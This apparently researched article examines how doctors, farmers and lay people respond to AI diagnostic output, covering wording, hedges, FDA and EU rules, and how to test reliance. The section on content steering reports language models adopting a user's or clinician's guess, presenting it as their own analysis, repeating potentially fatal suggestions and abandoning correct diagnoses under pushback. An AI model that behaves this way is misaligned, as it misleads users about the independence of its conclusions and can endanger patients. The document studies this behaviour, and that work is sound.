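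Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected the physicians. Part of the explanation may be that people who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. Lay people started at 69.7%, and with only two possible answers, anyone who accepted a wrong prediction was wrong. The researchers also compared the physicians with 320 medical students on the same task, and a larger share of the students were right only when the AI was right. This supports their conclusion, although the measure also counts students who rejected a wrong prediction and then gave a different wrong diagnosis.

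Written explanations helped physicians judge their own accuracy. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with a written explanation and 0.08 without AI.

### What helped radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared ways of presenting a language model's diagnosis in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, published in *npj Digital Medicine*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, and every case included a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without the model's output. The others saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

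| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Share who followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% for the first item, 80% for any item | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% for the first item |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (p = 0.001) | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists notice GPT-4's mistakes. The last column supports this only weakly, because radiologists rejected wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw almost no reasoning. They followed correct diagnoses slightly more often with the reasoning, and GPT-4 was also right more often in that format. When the researchers kept only the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. Radiologists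 were then right in 94.0% of cases with the reasoning and 95.8% with the list. But this comparison leaves out cases where the format could have made the most difference, so it doesn't settle whether the reasoning helped.

The list's effect on wrong diagnoses is more striking. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so the reader stops considering others. The evidence comes from only seven cases in which the first item was wrong, but it is a reason for caution about the common advice to give several diagnoses instead of one. A list should include a way for the reader to reject every diagnosis on it.

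Explanations can help specialists working in their own field. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI*, 76 dermatologists had an average balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 79.9% with AI predictions and 82.7% with explanations added. However, 20 of them did worse with the explanations. Xu says in MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner".

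A chat assistant usually doesn't know whether its reader is a beginner, but it can still choose reasons that a beginner could use. For a beginner to use a reason, they must be able to observe the sign it describes, and that sign must be more common with one cause than with the others. A beginner can see that "one half does not match the other," for example, but this does little to distinguish melanoma from a harmless irregular mole.

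### How a user's guess returns as the model's conclusion

People often include a theory in their question. A farmer whose neighbour has suggested early blight, a fungal disease, might ask an assistant how to treat it on tomatoes. If the answer discusses early blight, he may think the assistant has independently reached the same diagnosis, when it has only repeated the neighbour's suggestion.

In a March 2026 preprint, *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues measured this effect in medicine. They tested eight language models on 61 published hospital cases. Some models ran at several reasoning settings, making 21 versions in total. Each version first suggested diagnoses and next steps from the case alone. It then received the same case with a simulated clinician's ideas and an instruction to do its own analysis.

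Lopez and colleagues call the result *content steering*, meaning that a model includes the clinician's ideas more often after seeing them. At least three of the model's diagnoses matched the clinician's in 65.8% of runs before it saw the clinician's ideas and in 93.5% afterwards. The reader can't easily detect the change, because the model presents the borrowed diagnoses as its own analysis.

When the clinician's list included the correct diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often on average, though they may have copied some of these answers. When the list omitted the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average, but the drop varied widely by model. It was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting had no drop.

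The misleading clinician also proposed harmful next steps in treatment and testing. Over 20 runs per case, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps that expert raters considered potentially fatal, while Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting repeated 11.1%.

A farmer who mentions his guess gets weaker evidence from the assistant's answer, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 40% chance that his plants have early blight. An assistant that hasn't heard his guess suggests early blight for 60% of plants that have it and 15% of plants that don't. Its suggestion has a likelihood ratio of 0.60 / 0.15 = 4, which raises the chance of early blight to about 73%. An assistant that has heard the guess suggests early blight for 95% of plants that have it and 80% of plants that don't. That ratio is about 1.2, which raises the chance to only about 44%.

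| | Odds of early blight after the suggestion | Chance of early blight |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant hasn't heard the guess | 0.67 × 4 = 2.67 | 73% |
| Assistant has heard the guess | 0.67 × 1.2 = 0.8 | 44% |

Even if the two answers are identical, the second should hardly change the farmer's mind. If he treats it as an independent opinion, he makes the same mistake as the Danish physicians who counted the dipstick result twice.

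A model that changes its diagnosis less often when challenged would not necessarily be better. In another test, a simulated clinician argued with each model. GPT-4o switched from a correct diagnosis to a plausible wrong one in 97% of runs. Versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering did so in only 6% to 7%, but when they were wrong and the clinician argued for the right diagnosis, they switched to it only about 27% of the time.

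Admitting doubt worked better. Misleading input from a clinician had reduced the share of runs in which GPT-5 included the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. Lopez and colleagues eliminated this drop by adding a statement to the input that began "I am not confident in my reasoning", and the statement did not reduce the benefit of good input. It was less reliable against the most dangerous advice, since GPT-5 still repeated many of the potentially fatal steps.

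The clinicians were simulated, so the size of the effect could differ with real patients or farmers, and newer models may behave differently. The advice takes little effort to follow, however. A user can describe what he sees and ask for possible causes before mentioning his own theory. If he has already mentioned it, the assistant can identify it as the user's theory and say which of his observations support it.

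### What hedges, scores and disclaimers change

A *hedge* is a word or phrase that softens a claim, such as "possibly" or "I'm not sure". *U-Lens* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that expressions of uncertainty can affect people's trust in an answer and their decisions. An effect on one does not guarantee an effect on the other.

Wording seems to matter. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers that began "I'm not sure, but...", while an impersonal statement of uncertainty worked less well. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) describe this result in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* and report their own experiment on other ways to show uncertainty. They gave 192 Americans without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from a language model. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could open links or search the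 web before deciding.

One group saw only the answers. A second group also saw one uncertainty score for each whole answer, and a third saw a diagram of the reasoning with a score for each step. For a fourth group, the software highlighted in red the words where the model's uncertainty was highest.

| What people saw | Agreed with the model | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
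| Answer only | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One score | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Score for each step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Highlighted words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Highlighting made people agree with the model significantly more often, and agreement rose by a similar amount for right and wrong answers. This may be because readers took the unmarked words as reliable, much as the mammogram readers may have taken an unmarked region as clear. Both kinds of score lowered people's confidence in their own answers but did not significantly change how often they agreed with the model. None of the formats significantly changed accuracy.

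The step scores also had the unwelcome effect of making people check less. People who saw them opened fewer links and searched the web for about 25% of questions, compared with 34% for people who saw only the answer. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the scores to judge reliability and felt less need to look elsewhere. But the diagram alone may have had this effect. One participant skipped checking because the tool seemed to summarise everything important.

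The scores may also have been poor guides to which answers were right. The single score was the model's own estimate, and models are bad at making such estimates. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes research in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. Scores are *calibrated* if, for example, 70% of the answers scored at 70% are right. Confidence that stays the same regardless of quality doesn't help the user tell good answers from bad ones. The traffic light that improved physicians' reasoning scores used ratings from three other models, which may be why it did better.

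General disclaimers have weaker support. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), participants read paragraphs of advice under different disclaimer conditions and gave 378 sets of ratings. They rated their trust at 3.94 out of 5 on average and generally found the advice credible whatever the disclaimer. They rated the disclaimers' influence on them as moderate, at 3.25 out of 5 on average. These ratings don't show whether anyone would have acted differently. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Metzger and colleagues in which statements about a model's limitations did reduce excessive trust.

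The first-person hedge therefore has the best evidence of improving decisions. Highlighted words also changed decisions, but they made people follow wrong answers as well as right ones. The step scores changed how much people checked, while the single score changed only how sure they felt. *The Transparency Trap* measured only what people said about their trust.

### The case against hedging

A hedge can protect a user from a bad answer by making her less likely to follow it, but it can also make her less likely to follow a good one. In the dermatology experiment, lay people were right 69.7% of the time alone and 75.8% of the time with AI. A disclaimer that persuaded them to ignore the AI completely would have erased that gain of about six percentage points.

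Hedging every answer doesn't help either. If "I may be wrong" appears under both right and wrong answers, a reader can't use it to tell them apart, and she will probably learn to skip it. Busy professionals may skip other parts of the answer too. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 clinicians work through complex cases and found that they disliked probabilistic language. When using a chat assistant, they often scanned the answer for one detail that confirmed their view and then moved on. Such a reader might well miss a qualification in the fourth paragraph.

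Vague answers can also leave out useful information. "Many things can cause a changing mole, so consult a professional" is true, but it omits the signs that would make the appointment urgent. The user may wait weeks when the assistant could have told her to see someone within days. None of the experiments above measured such delays, so it is unclear how common they are. An answer that lists ten causes of chest pain, from a pulled muscle to a heart attack, could do more harm than a wrong but decisive answer if the reader chooses the most comforting cause.

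This is a strong objection to vague answers but a weaker one to answers that admit uncertainty, because these can still include a firm instruction. For example, "I can't tell whether this is a heart attack, but call an ambulance now" makes clear what to do without giving a diagnosis. Calling is justified even if a heart attack isn't the most likely explanation, because waiting could do so much harm. The same reasoning can support a firm instruction not to act. For example, a farmer who doesn't know why his plants are yellow has good reason not to buy a fungicide yet.

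Models do not reliably make this distinction unprompted. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* cites findings that models tend to favour decisive answers over hedged ones, and that they are less likely to explain probabilities when a situation is severe or the user sounds anxious. Xu wants a health assistant to be able to tell users, "You should not rely heavily on this answer". In the Columbia DBMI article, he also suggests that it help patients prepare for an appointment by listing what they have noticed, what remains uncertain and what they want to ask, which would be more useful to the doctor than a finished diagnosis.

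### One answer about yellow tomato leaves, written twice

Suppose a farmer writes that the lower leaves of his tomato plants are turning yellow, that his neighbour thinks it is early blight, and that he wants to know what to spray. An assistant could answer as if the cause were established:

> Your tomatoes have early blight, a fungal disease that starts on the lower leaves and moves up the plant. Yellowing at the bottom is a classic sign. Spray all your plants with a copper fungicide today, and repeat every seven days until the yellowing stops.

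It could also treat early blight as one possibility:

> I can't tell from your description why the leaves are yellow, so I'd wait to spray until you've checked the lower leaves of about ten plants in different parts of the field. The most likely cause is too little nitrogen, which turns the oldest leaves evenly yellow. It best fits what you've told me because you didn't mention any spots, and fungicide won't help. The next most likely is early blight, as your neighbour suspects, which causes brown spots with rings inside them, like a target. The third is a wilt disease, which makes plants droop in the heat and causes brown streaks inside the stem that you can see by cutting it lengthways near the ground. Spraying the leaves won't cure it. If you find ringed spots on several plants, I'd remove the affected leaves and use a fungicide approved for early blight on tomatoes, following the label.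 If you don't find any, I wouldn't use a fungicide. If you see large, dark, wet-looking patches that are spreading fast, you should contact an agricultural adviser today, because it could be late blight, which can destroy a crop within days. I'd also ask an adviser if none of these descriptions fits.

The words "Your tomatoes have" in the first answer present a prediction as a confirmed cause. The second answer starts with a first-person hedge, the type that reduced reliance on wrong answers in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. The advice comes in the same sentence, so a farmer who reads only that sentence still learns that he shouldn't spray yet.

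Both answers give reasons, but the first answer's reason doesn't help the farmer choose between causes, because yellow lower leaves are common in all three conditions. The second answer relies on spots and streaks, which he can see for himself and which are much more common with one cause than with the others. Looking for them is a confirming step, like a dairy farmer's check of the milk. But it isn't a laboratory test, and other leaf diseases can produce similar spots, so early blight would remain a probable diagnosis even after the check.

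The answer includes the reason for its ranking so that the farmer can correct it. If the leaves have spots and he forgot to mention them, he knows that the first item should move down. The answer includes no percentages because the assistant has no reliable way to calculate them. It lists three causes because each calls for a different response, and it ends with what to do if none fits. That last sentence is included because the radiologists often accepted the first item on a list when it was wrong. The answer also identifies early blight as the neighbour's guess, so the farmer is less likely to count that guess as a second opinion.

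The spray instruction changes most. The first answer tells the farmer to spray unconditionally, and its stopping rule could keep him spraying for weeks. If the plants lack nitrogen, fungicide won't stop the yellowing, and he may conclude that he needs to spray more. The second answer tells him to spray only if he finds ringed spots on several plants, and explains what to do if he finds none. Late blight gets a separate instruction because he could lose the crop if he waits. The assistant can include that instruction even if it doesn't think late blight is likely.

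The second answer is about four times as long as the first, and a farmer reading it on a phone in the field may not finish it. Since a chat assistant can ask questions, it could begin with a shorter reply:

> It could be early blight, but yellow leaves alone aren't enough to confirm it. I'd hold off on spraying for now. Do the lower leaves have brown spots with rings inside them? If you see dark, wet-looking patches spreading fast, I'd suggest contacting an adviser today.

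This version keeps the hedge, the check and the urgent exception, but leaves out the other causes until the farmer replies. It would fail if the farmer bought the fungicide without replying. Nobody has yet tested either version with farmers, and a test would have to record what they sprayed as well as how much they trusted the answer.

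## What regulators require of recommendations and alerts

Makers of medical software in the US have less freedom than makers of general chat assistants to decide how firmly their software words an answer, because the content and wording of an output help determine whether the software is legally a medical device. The FDA explains how it makes this distinction in its current guidance on clinical decision support software, dated 29 January 2026.

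The maker of software classified as a device has to follow the FDA's device rules, which often require clearance or approval before sale. A company that meets those rules may still sell software that gives a doctor exact instructions. The guidance interprets a binding statute but is not itself binding.

### Four criteria for exemption

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. As FDA explains, software is exempt only if it meets all four criteria:

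1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
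4. It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The first two criteria concern the software's inputs, and software that fails either one is a device, however its output is worded. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. Software that ranks possible diagnoses from a medical image is a device because it analyses the image, even though the FDA accepts ranked lists in other software. The mammography and melanoma tools in the earlier experiments would fail the criteria for the same reason.

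The choice between a flag, a list and a recommendation matters most for the third criterion, because the FDA uses that choice to distinguish informing a professional's judgement from directing it.

For the fourth, the FDA recommends that the maker identify the intended users and patients, the inputs, and how it developed and validated the algorithm. The output should also flag missing or unexpected patient data for the professional. Software that lists options can fail this test. In one of the FDA's examples, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. The software is a device because the doctor can't tell which information it used, whether the validation cases were separate from the training cases, or which variables mattered most.

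Reviewing the basis of a recommendation is not the same as confirming it, which takes new evidence.

### How the guidance treats each kind of output

| Output for a professional | Status under the 2026 guidance |
|---|---|
| A list of options, ranked or unranked | Exempt if the decision is not time-critical and the software meets the other criteria |
| One recommendation, when only one option is clinically appropriate | Fails the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if the software otherwise qualifies |
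| One specific recommendation, when several options are appropriate | Device |
| A risk score or alert for a time-critical event | Device |
| A directive | Device |

The FDA regulates sepsis alerts as it does directives, even if the alerts recommend no action. Some developers had expected the agency to treat predictions more leniently than diagnoses. Health policy researcher Christina Silcox, quoted in MedTech Dive's report on the 2022 guidance, said they reasoned that their software only predicted that patients would develop sepsis, not that they already had it. That distinction is sound as a matter of evidence, but it didn't exempt the software from regulation.

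FDA exempts other alerts, including warnings about drug interactions, reminders about overdue blood tests, and notices that advise a doctor to cancel a duplicate test. The last two each point to a single action. FDA seems to treat them differently from a sepsis alert because they compare an order or a record with established information, without inferring that the patient has a new disease.

### What changed from the 2022 version

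The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and corrected the new version on 29 January. Under the 2022 version, software that gave one specific answer instead of a list was a device. The FDA now intends to use *enforcement discretion* when only one option is clinically appropriate, meaning it will not enforce the device requirements even though the software fails the third criterion. FDA Law Blog questions why the agency didn't interpret the criterion more broadly, and notes that the agency can withdraw its discretion later.

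The FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias from the third criterion to the fourth, according to FDA Law Blog. This changes the reasoning more than the result. The bias was previously a reason to prefer lists to single answers, while the fourth criterion concerns whether professionals can review the basis for a recommendation before acting. The FDA also removed most references to time-critical use from its discussion of the third criterion, but its examples of time-critical software now generally fail both criteria.

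The rules for risk scores are less clear. King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* observes that in 2022 the FDA counted any risk score for a specific disease as a specific output, a point the agency's earlier draft had left unclear. FDA Law Blog reports that the FDA deleted this statement on 6 January and extended its discretion to some scores. One such score predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. A version that predicts an event within 24 hours would still need FDA review. The blog says it is unclear what time frame separates the two.

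The 29 January document adds to the confusion because it still contains the 2022 sentence on risk scores, along with older passages on automation bias and time-critical use. Its revision note lists only a minor correction, the deletion of a reference to time-critical decisions to match the 6 January update. The risk-score sentence is therefore probably a leftover, not a change of policy. A company with a long-term risk score would be wise to ask the FDA before relying on either reading.

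Commentators disagree about how much the FDA has relaxed its rules. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental, while Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* describes a significant relaxation. Very little has changed for sepsis alerts, but the updates could determine whether the maker of software that gives a single recommendation or a long-term risk score needs clearance.

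### Three outputs classified

Suppose a hospital's software sends a nurse this message:

> Possible sepsis. Score 34. Please assess the patient.

This software is a device. The FDA gives almost the same example, an alert that a patient may have a life-threatening condition such as stroke or sepsis. The software fails the third criterion because it gives a specific diagnostic output for an urgent decision, and the fourth because the nurse is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the alert. Including the words "possible" and "please" in the alert doesn't change this. The software might also fail the first criterion, since the FDA counts hourly heart rate and oxygen readings from a patient's record as a pattern.

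Classification doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked the software. When the 2022 guidance came out, Epic's widely used sepsis tool had no FDA clearance, according to MedTech Dive.

The second message goes to a doctor who has already diagnosed a bladder infection and has time to choose a drug:

> Drug A, drug B and drug C are options to consider. All three appear in the current guideline for this diagnosis. This patient's record contains no allergy information.

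This is probably exempt. It resembles the FDA's examples, such as a list of approved treatments for a patient with asthma. To meet the fourth criterion, the software would also have to show the guideline and its date, the information it took from the record, and how that information matched the guideline. The allergy note helps by showing the doctor what to ask before prescribing.

The third message concerns the same patient:

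> Recommended treatment: drug A.

If drugs B and C would also be appropriate, this is a specific treatment output and the software is a device. If the patient's allergies and kidney function rule out the other two, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules, provided the software meets the remaining criteria. The same sentence can therefore have a different regulatory status for different patients. A developer relying on the FDA's discretion would need software that recognises when a second option exists and displays it.

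### Why software for patients is different

The statute exempts recommendations only when they are made to health care professionals. Software that gives patients or carers recommendations about a disease is therefore a device, even if it presents them as a careful list. One of the FDA's examples is software that calculates insulin doses for a person with diabetes. Under other policies, the FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules for some low-risk software, so it doesn't review every health app.

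Patients may be less able to judge whether an output is reliable, which is a practical reason for treating them differently. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA raised this concern in an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI. The melanoma experiment supports the concern, since wrong predictions misled lay people far more than physicians.

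Chat assistants are harder to classify because the legal definition of a device depends on what the maker intends the product to do. A general assistant may fall outside the definition even if people ask it about their moles. The FDA acknowledges that open-ended input makes it difficult to confine a product to its intended use, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). A conversation may also begin with information and end with an instruction. The agency is considering whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes an output for patients less directive, but it has little reason to assume so because the evidence for general disclaimers is weak.

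The discussion paper proposes judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. It suggests that the difference between informing and directing may be a continuum, which fits chat answers better than a sharp line. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two-part approach but wants the FDA to exclude software that the law does not define as a device.

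More directive advice isn't always more dangerous, as when software tells someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. The FDA recognises that software can do harm by urging too little care as well as too much. None of this is a rule yet, and Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the discussion paper is not even draft guidance.

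### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies certain systems as high-risk, mainly by their purpose, and sets requirements for their design. It has no exemption for software that offers a list. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or have them developed, to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

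They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly with systems that give information or recommendations for human decisions. Under Article 26, a hospital that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Awareness is a modest goal, because a company doesn't have to show that users reject wrong outputs. Physicians trained to evaluate AI critically still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. The right to override an output may also be little help to a junior doctor who is afraid to contradict the software on the record.

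Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities. Two officers comparing the same photographs could satisfy this rule without adding any independent evidence.

Medical software usually becomes high-risk through the EU's device rules. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an outside conformity assessment. The Medical Device Regulation generally requires that assessment for software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. A sepsis alert would almost certainly be high-risk. The list of three antibiotics might be too, if the software uses AI, even though it is probably exempt in the US. The Act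 separately lists systems that triage emergency patients or classify emergency calls, which could include software like that in the crisis line experiment.

These duties do not apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply to the separately listed uses, including emergency triage, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed that these requirements no longer apply directly to medical devices, so manufacturers should check the law again before planning for 2028.

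### The legal position of farm tools

Neither the US nor the EU has a comparable rule on how farm diagnostic tools word an alert or recommendation. The US definition of a device includes products for diagnosing disease "in man or other animals", as Hardian Health quotes it, so a mastitis detector could qualify. The FDA doesn't require premarket approval for veterinary devices, but their makers remain responsible for safety, effectiveness and labelling. The guidance on decision support concerns professionals licensed to administer health care and doesn't discuss farmers or vets. A crop app falls outside the device definition, which covers disease only in people and other animals.

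The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers only products for human use, and the AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include diagnosing livestock or crops. Article 14 of the AI Act therefore does not apply to smaXtec's alerts or Plantix's diagnoses just because they use AI.

The law controls treatment more closely than it controls alerts. Under the EU's Veterinary Medicines Regulation, a vet may prescribe an antibiotic only after a clinical examination or another proper assessment of the animal's health. The EU's directive on sustainable pesticide use asks professional users to monitor pests and, where feasible, consider thresholds before spraying. These rules require something close to a confirming step, whatever raised the suspicion. But a farmer who still has antibiotics from an earlier prescription decides whether an alert is enough reason to use them.

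### Whether rules about wording can work

A regulator can inspect the wording of an output before anyone uses it, but needs a study to find out how doctors respond to it. Wording is therefore a convenient way to decide which software needs closer review. The FDA also has a plausible reason for concern, because a doctor in a hurry has little chance to question an answer.

The FDA's evidence for preferring lists is weaker. The source it cites on automation bias is a 2004 aerospace conference paper about time-critical systems. In the more recent sepsis trial, physicians who saw lists did not make better decisions than those who saw one recommendation. A ranked list can also steer its reader, as when radiologists accepted a wrong first item. Yet the FDA may exempt a ranked list while treating a single recommendation as a device.

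Critics also argued that the 2022 version exceeded the statute by imposing conditions that Congress had not, and so held back useful software, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports. Senator Bill Cassidy made a similar complaint in 2024, according to Medmarc. The third criterion mentions neither lists nor urgency. The FDA still has a good reason to consider urgency, because the fourth criterion concerns independent review, and a doctor without time for that review has to rely on the output. This reason does less to justify the preference for lists, since a doctor with enough time can also review the basis for a single recommendation.

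A rule about the form of the output can also encourage bad design. Under the 2022 version, a developer whose software found only one suitable drug had a reason to add an unsuitable second one, so that the output looked like a list. The new enforcement discretion removes much of that incentive but creates a different risk. FDA Law Blog accepts that the FDA was sometimes too strict with low-risk software, but warns that risk scores and likely diagnoses could harm patients if nobody has properly validated them. The maker of an exempt product should describe its validation studies, but the FDA doesn't check them before the product is sold.

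Wording rules can therefore help a regulator choose what to review, but they can't establish that users will give an output the right weight. FDA notes in the guidance that some developers may need a more direct test, usability testing, to find out whether professionals can review the basis for a recommendation, but it sets no standard for passing.

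## Testing whether users treat a prediction as settled

The FDA sets no pass mark for usability testing, so a hospital that wants to know how its staff interpret an alert has to design its own test. A useful test records what users believe about each case and what they do next. Asking staff how much they rely on the software isn't enough. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice.

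### A test in six steps

A hospital could test a sepsis alert on the nurses and doctors who will receive it, using past cases with known outcomes:

1. Measure their decisions without the alert.
2. Randomly assign each person to one wording, keeping the facts and the accuracy the same.
3. Include alerts that the testers know to be wrong.
4. Ask for the chance of sepsis before and after the alert.
5. Offer a confirming test at a realistic cost.
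6. Record the action.

Asking participants for their own opinion before showing them the alert can affect the result. In *Thinking Twice* (2026), an experiment with 130 people, participants who had to attempt a task before using an AI did better than those who had its help from the start. A test that asks for a first opinion could therefore make an alert look safer than it is if the real alert won't ask for one. One solution is to add a group that sees the alert immediately.

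Another option is to collect the unaided judgements on a different day. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked radiologists to assess the same chest X-rays with and without AI, at least two weeks apart so that they would remember less. In another version of the experiment, the unaided reading always came first. The researchers found no sign that the order affected the quality of diagnoses, although radiologists got faster with practice.

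For the second step, the alternative messages should differ only in wording, whereas the crisis-line experiment changed the content as well as the tone. A hospital could compare "Sepsis detected. Score 34. About 26 in 100 such alerts are right" with the same message beginning "Possible sepsis" instead.

The test needs enough wrong alerts to measure how users respond to them. Dratsch and colleagues gave wrong suggestions for 12 of their 40 mammograms, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). If users follow 20% of 40 wrong alerts, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, and probably more if only a few people made all the decisions. The model's real mistakes are better test cases than invented ones, which may be easier to spot. The test should also include some patients who have sepsis but no alert.

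The cases a model gets wrong may be unusually hard, which is another reason to measure unaided decisions. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), physicians using AI were much less accurate on cases where it was wrong, but they did about as badly on those cases without it.

Participants should lose points for ordering the confirming test, because otherwise everyone would order it. Suppose they lose 10 points for treating a healthy patient, 30 for leaving a sick one untreated and two for ordering a test that is always right. Testing first is then the best choice when the chance of sepsis is between about 7% and 80%. At 40%, participants lose six points on average by treating immediately and two by testing first. At 90%, they lose only one on average by treating immediately. The study should also include cases outside this range, so that someone who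 orders the test every time doesn't get a perfect score. Few studies have included the option to order a test. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, found that researchers have mostly studied tasks in which people simply accept or reject the AI's advice.

The six steps produce four measures:

- **Following when right:** the share of right outputs that users follow.
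- **Following when wrong:** the share of wrong outputs that users follow.
- **Belief change:** how far users' estimates move, compared with how far Bayes' rule would move them.
- **Action without confirmation:** how often users treat without testing when the test was worth its cost.

### Comparing beliefs with Bayes' rule

Suppose a nurse thinks a patient has a 10% chance of sepsis, which is odds of 1 to 9. An alert with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90% has a likelihood ratio of 0.60 / 0.10 = 6, so under Bayes' rule it should raise her odds to 6 to 9, a chance of 40%. If she puts the chance at 90% after seeing the alert, she has multiplied her odds by 81 instead of 6, treating a fairly weak signal as almost conclusive.

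This comparison works only if she knows how accurate the alert is. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) explain that when people don't know how a message relates to the truth, Bayes' rule gives no single correct answer without further assumptions. In their experiment, 377 Americans estimated the chance that a person in a photograph was over 21, saw an AI's verdict and estimated again. Either estimate could determine their bonus, so they had a reason to answer both honestly. On average, their estimates moved seven percentage points towards the AI's verdict.

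The average doesn't show that people changed their beliefs most when the AI contradicted one they held strongly, even if they had been told the AI's accuracy. Under Bayes' rule, the same evidence usually changes a strongly held belief less than an uncertain one. For example, a likelihood ratio of 4 raises a 50% chance to 80%, but a 5% chance to only 17%. A hospital should therefore report belief changes separately for users who started out doubtful, unsure and nearly certain.

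The benchmark must also account for overlapping evidence, because the radiologist and the AI in the X-ray experiment looked at the same image. Agarwal and colleagues used the unaided readings to estimate how likely a disease was for each combination of radiologist's judgement and AI prediction. Compared with this benchmark, the 227 radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgements. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. Confident predictions improved the diagnoses and uncertain ones made them worse.

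### Why the acceptance rate misleads

Software companies can easily count how often users accept an output, but users can make worse decisions even when the acceptance rate is high. Suppose a hospital tests two wordings on 200 cases. Each case has two possible answers, and the AI is right in 160 cases.

| | Wording A | Wording B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs followed | 150 of 160 (94%) | 140 of 160 (88%) |
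| Wrong outputs followed | 30 of 40 (75%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Acceptance rate | 180 of 200 (90%) | 148 of 200 (74%) |
| Correct decisions | 160 of 200 (80%) | 172 of 200 (86%) |

When there are only two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong output chooses the right one. Wording A therefore leads to 150 + 10 = 160 correct decisions, and wording B to 140 + 32 = 172. Users shown wording A accept the AI's output more often but make 12 more mistakes, and they are no more accurate than the AI alone.

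Users with the same acceptance rate can make perfect or poor decisions. If 160 of 200 outputs are right, users who follow only those 160 accept 80% of outputs and are always correct. Users who follow 120 right outputs and all 40 wrong ones also accept 80%, but only 60% of their decisions are correct.

To judge either wording, we need to know how many cases users would get right without the AI. Both wordings lower users' accuracy if they would get 176 of the 200 cases right alone (88%), and raise it if they would get 152 right (76%). Suppose those 152 are 120 of the cases where the AI is right and 32 of the cases where it is wrong, and that users never abandon an answer that matches the AI's.

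| | Wording A | Wording B |
|---|---|---|
| Users' wrong answers corrected after seeing the AI | 30 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Users' right answers abandoned after seeing the AI | 22 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Change from 152 correct decisions | +8 | +20 |

Users who saw Wording B still followed eight wrong outputs, but they would have made the same eight mistakes without the AI, so it did not mislead them in any of the 200 cases.

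### Published measures and their weaknesses

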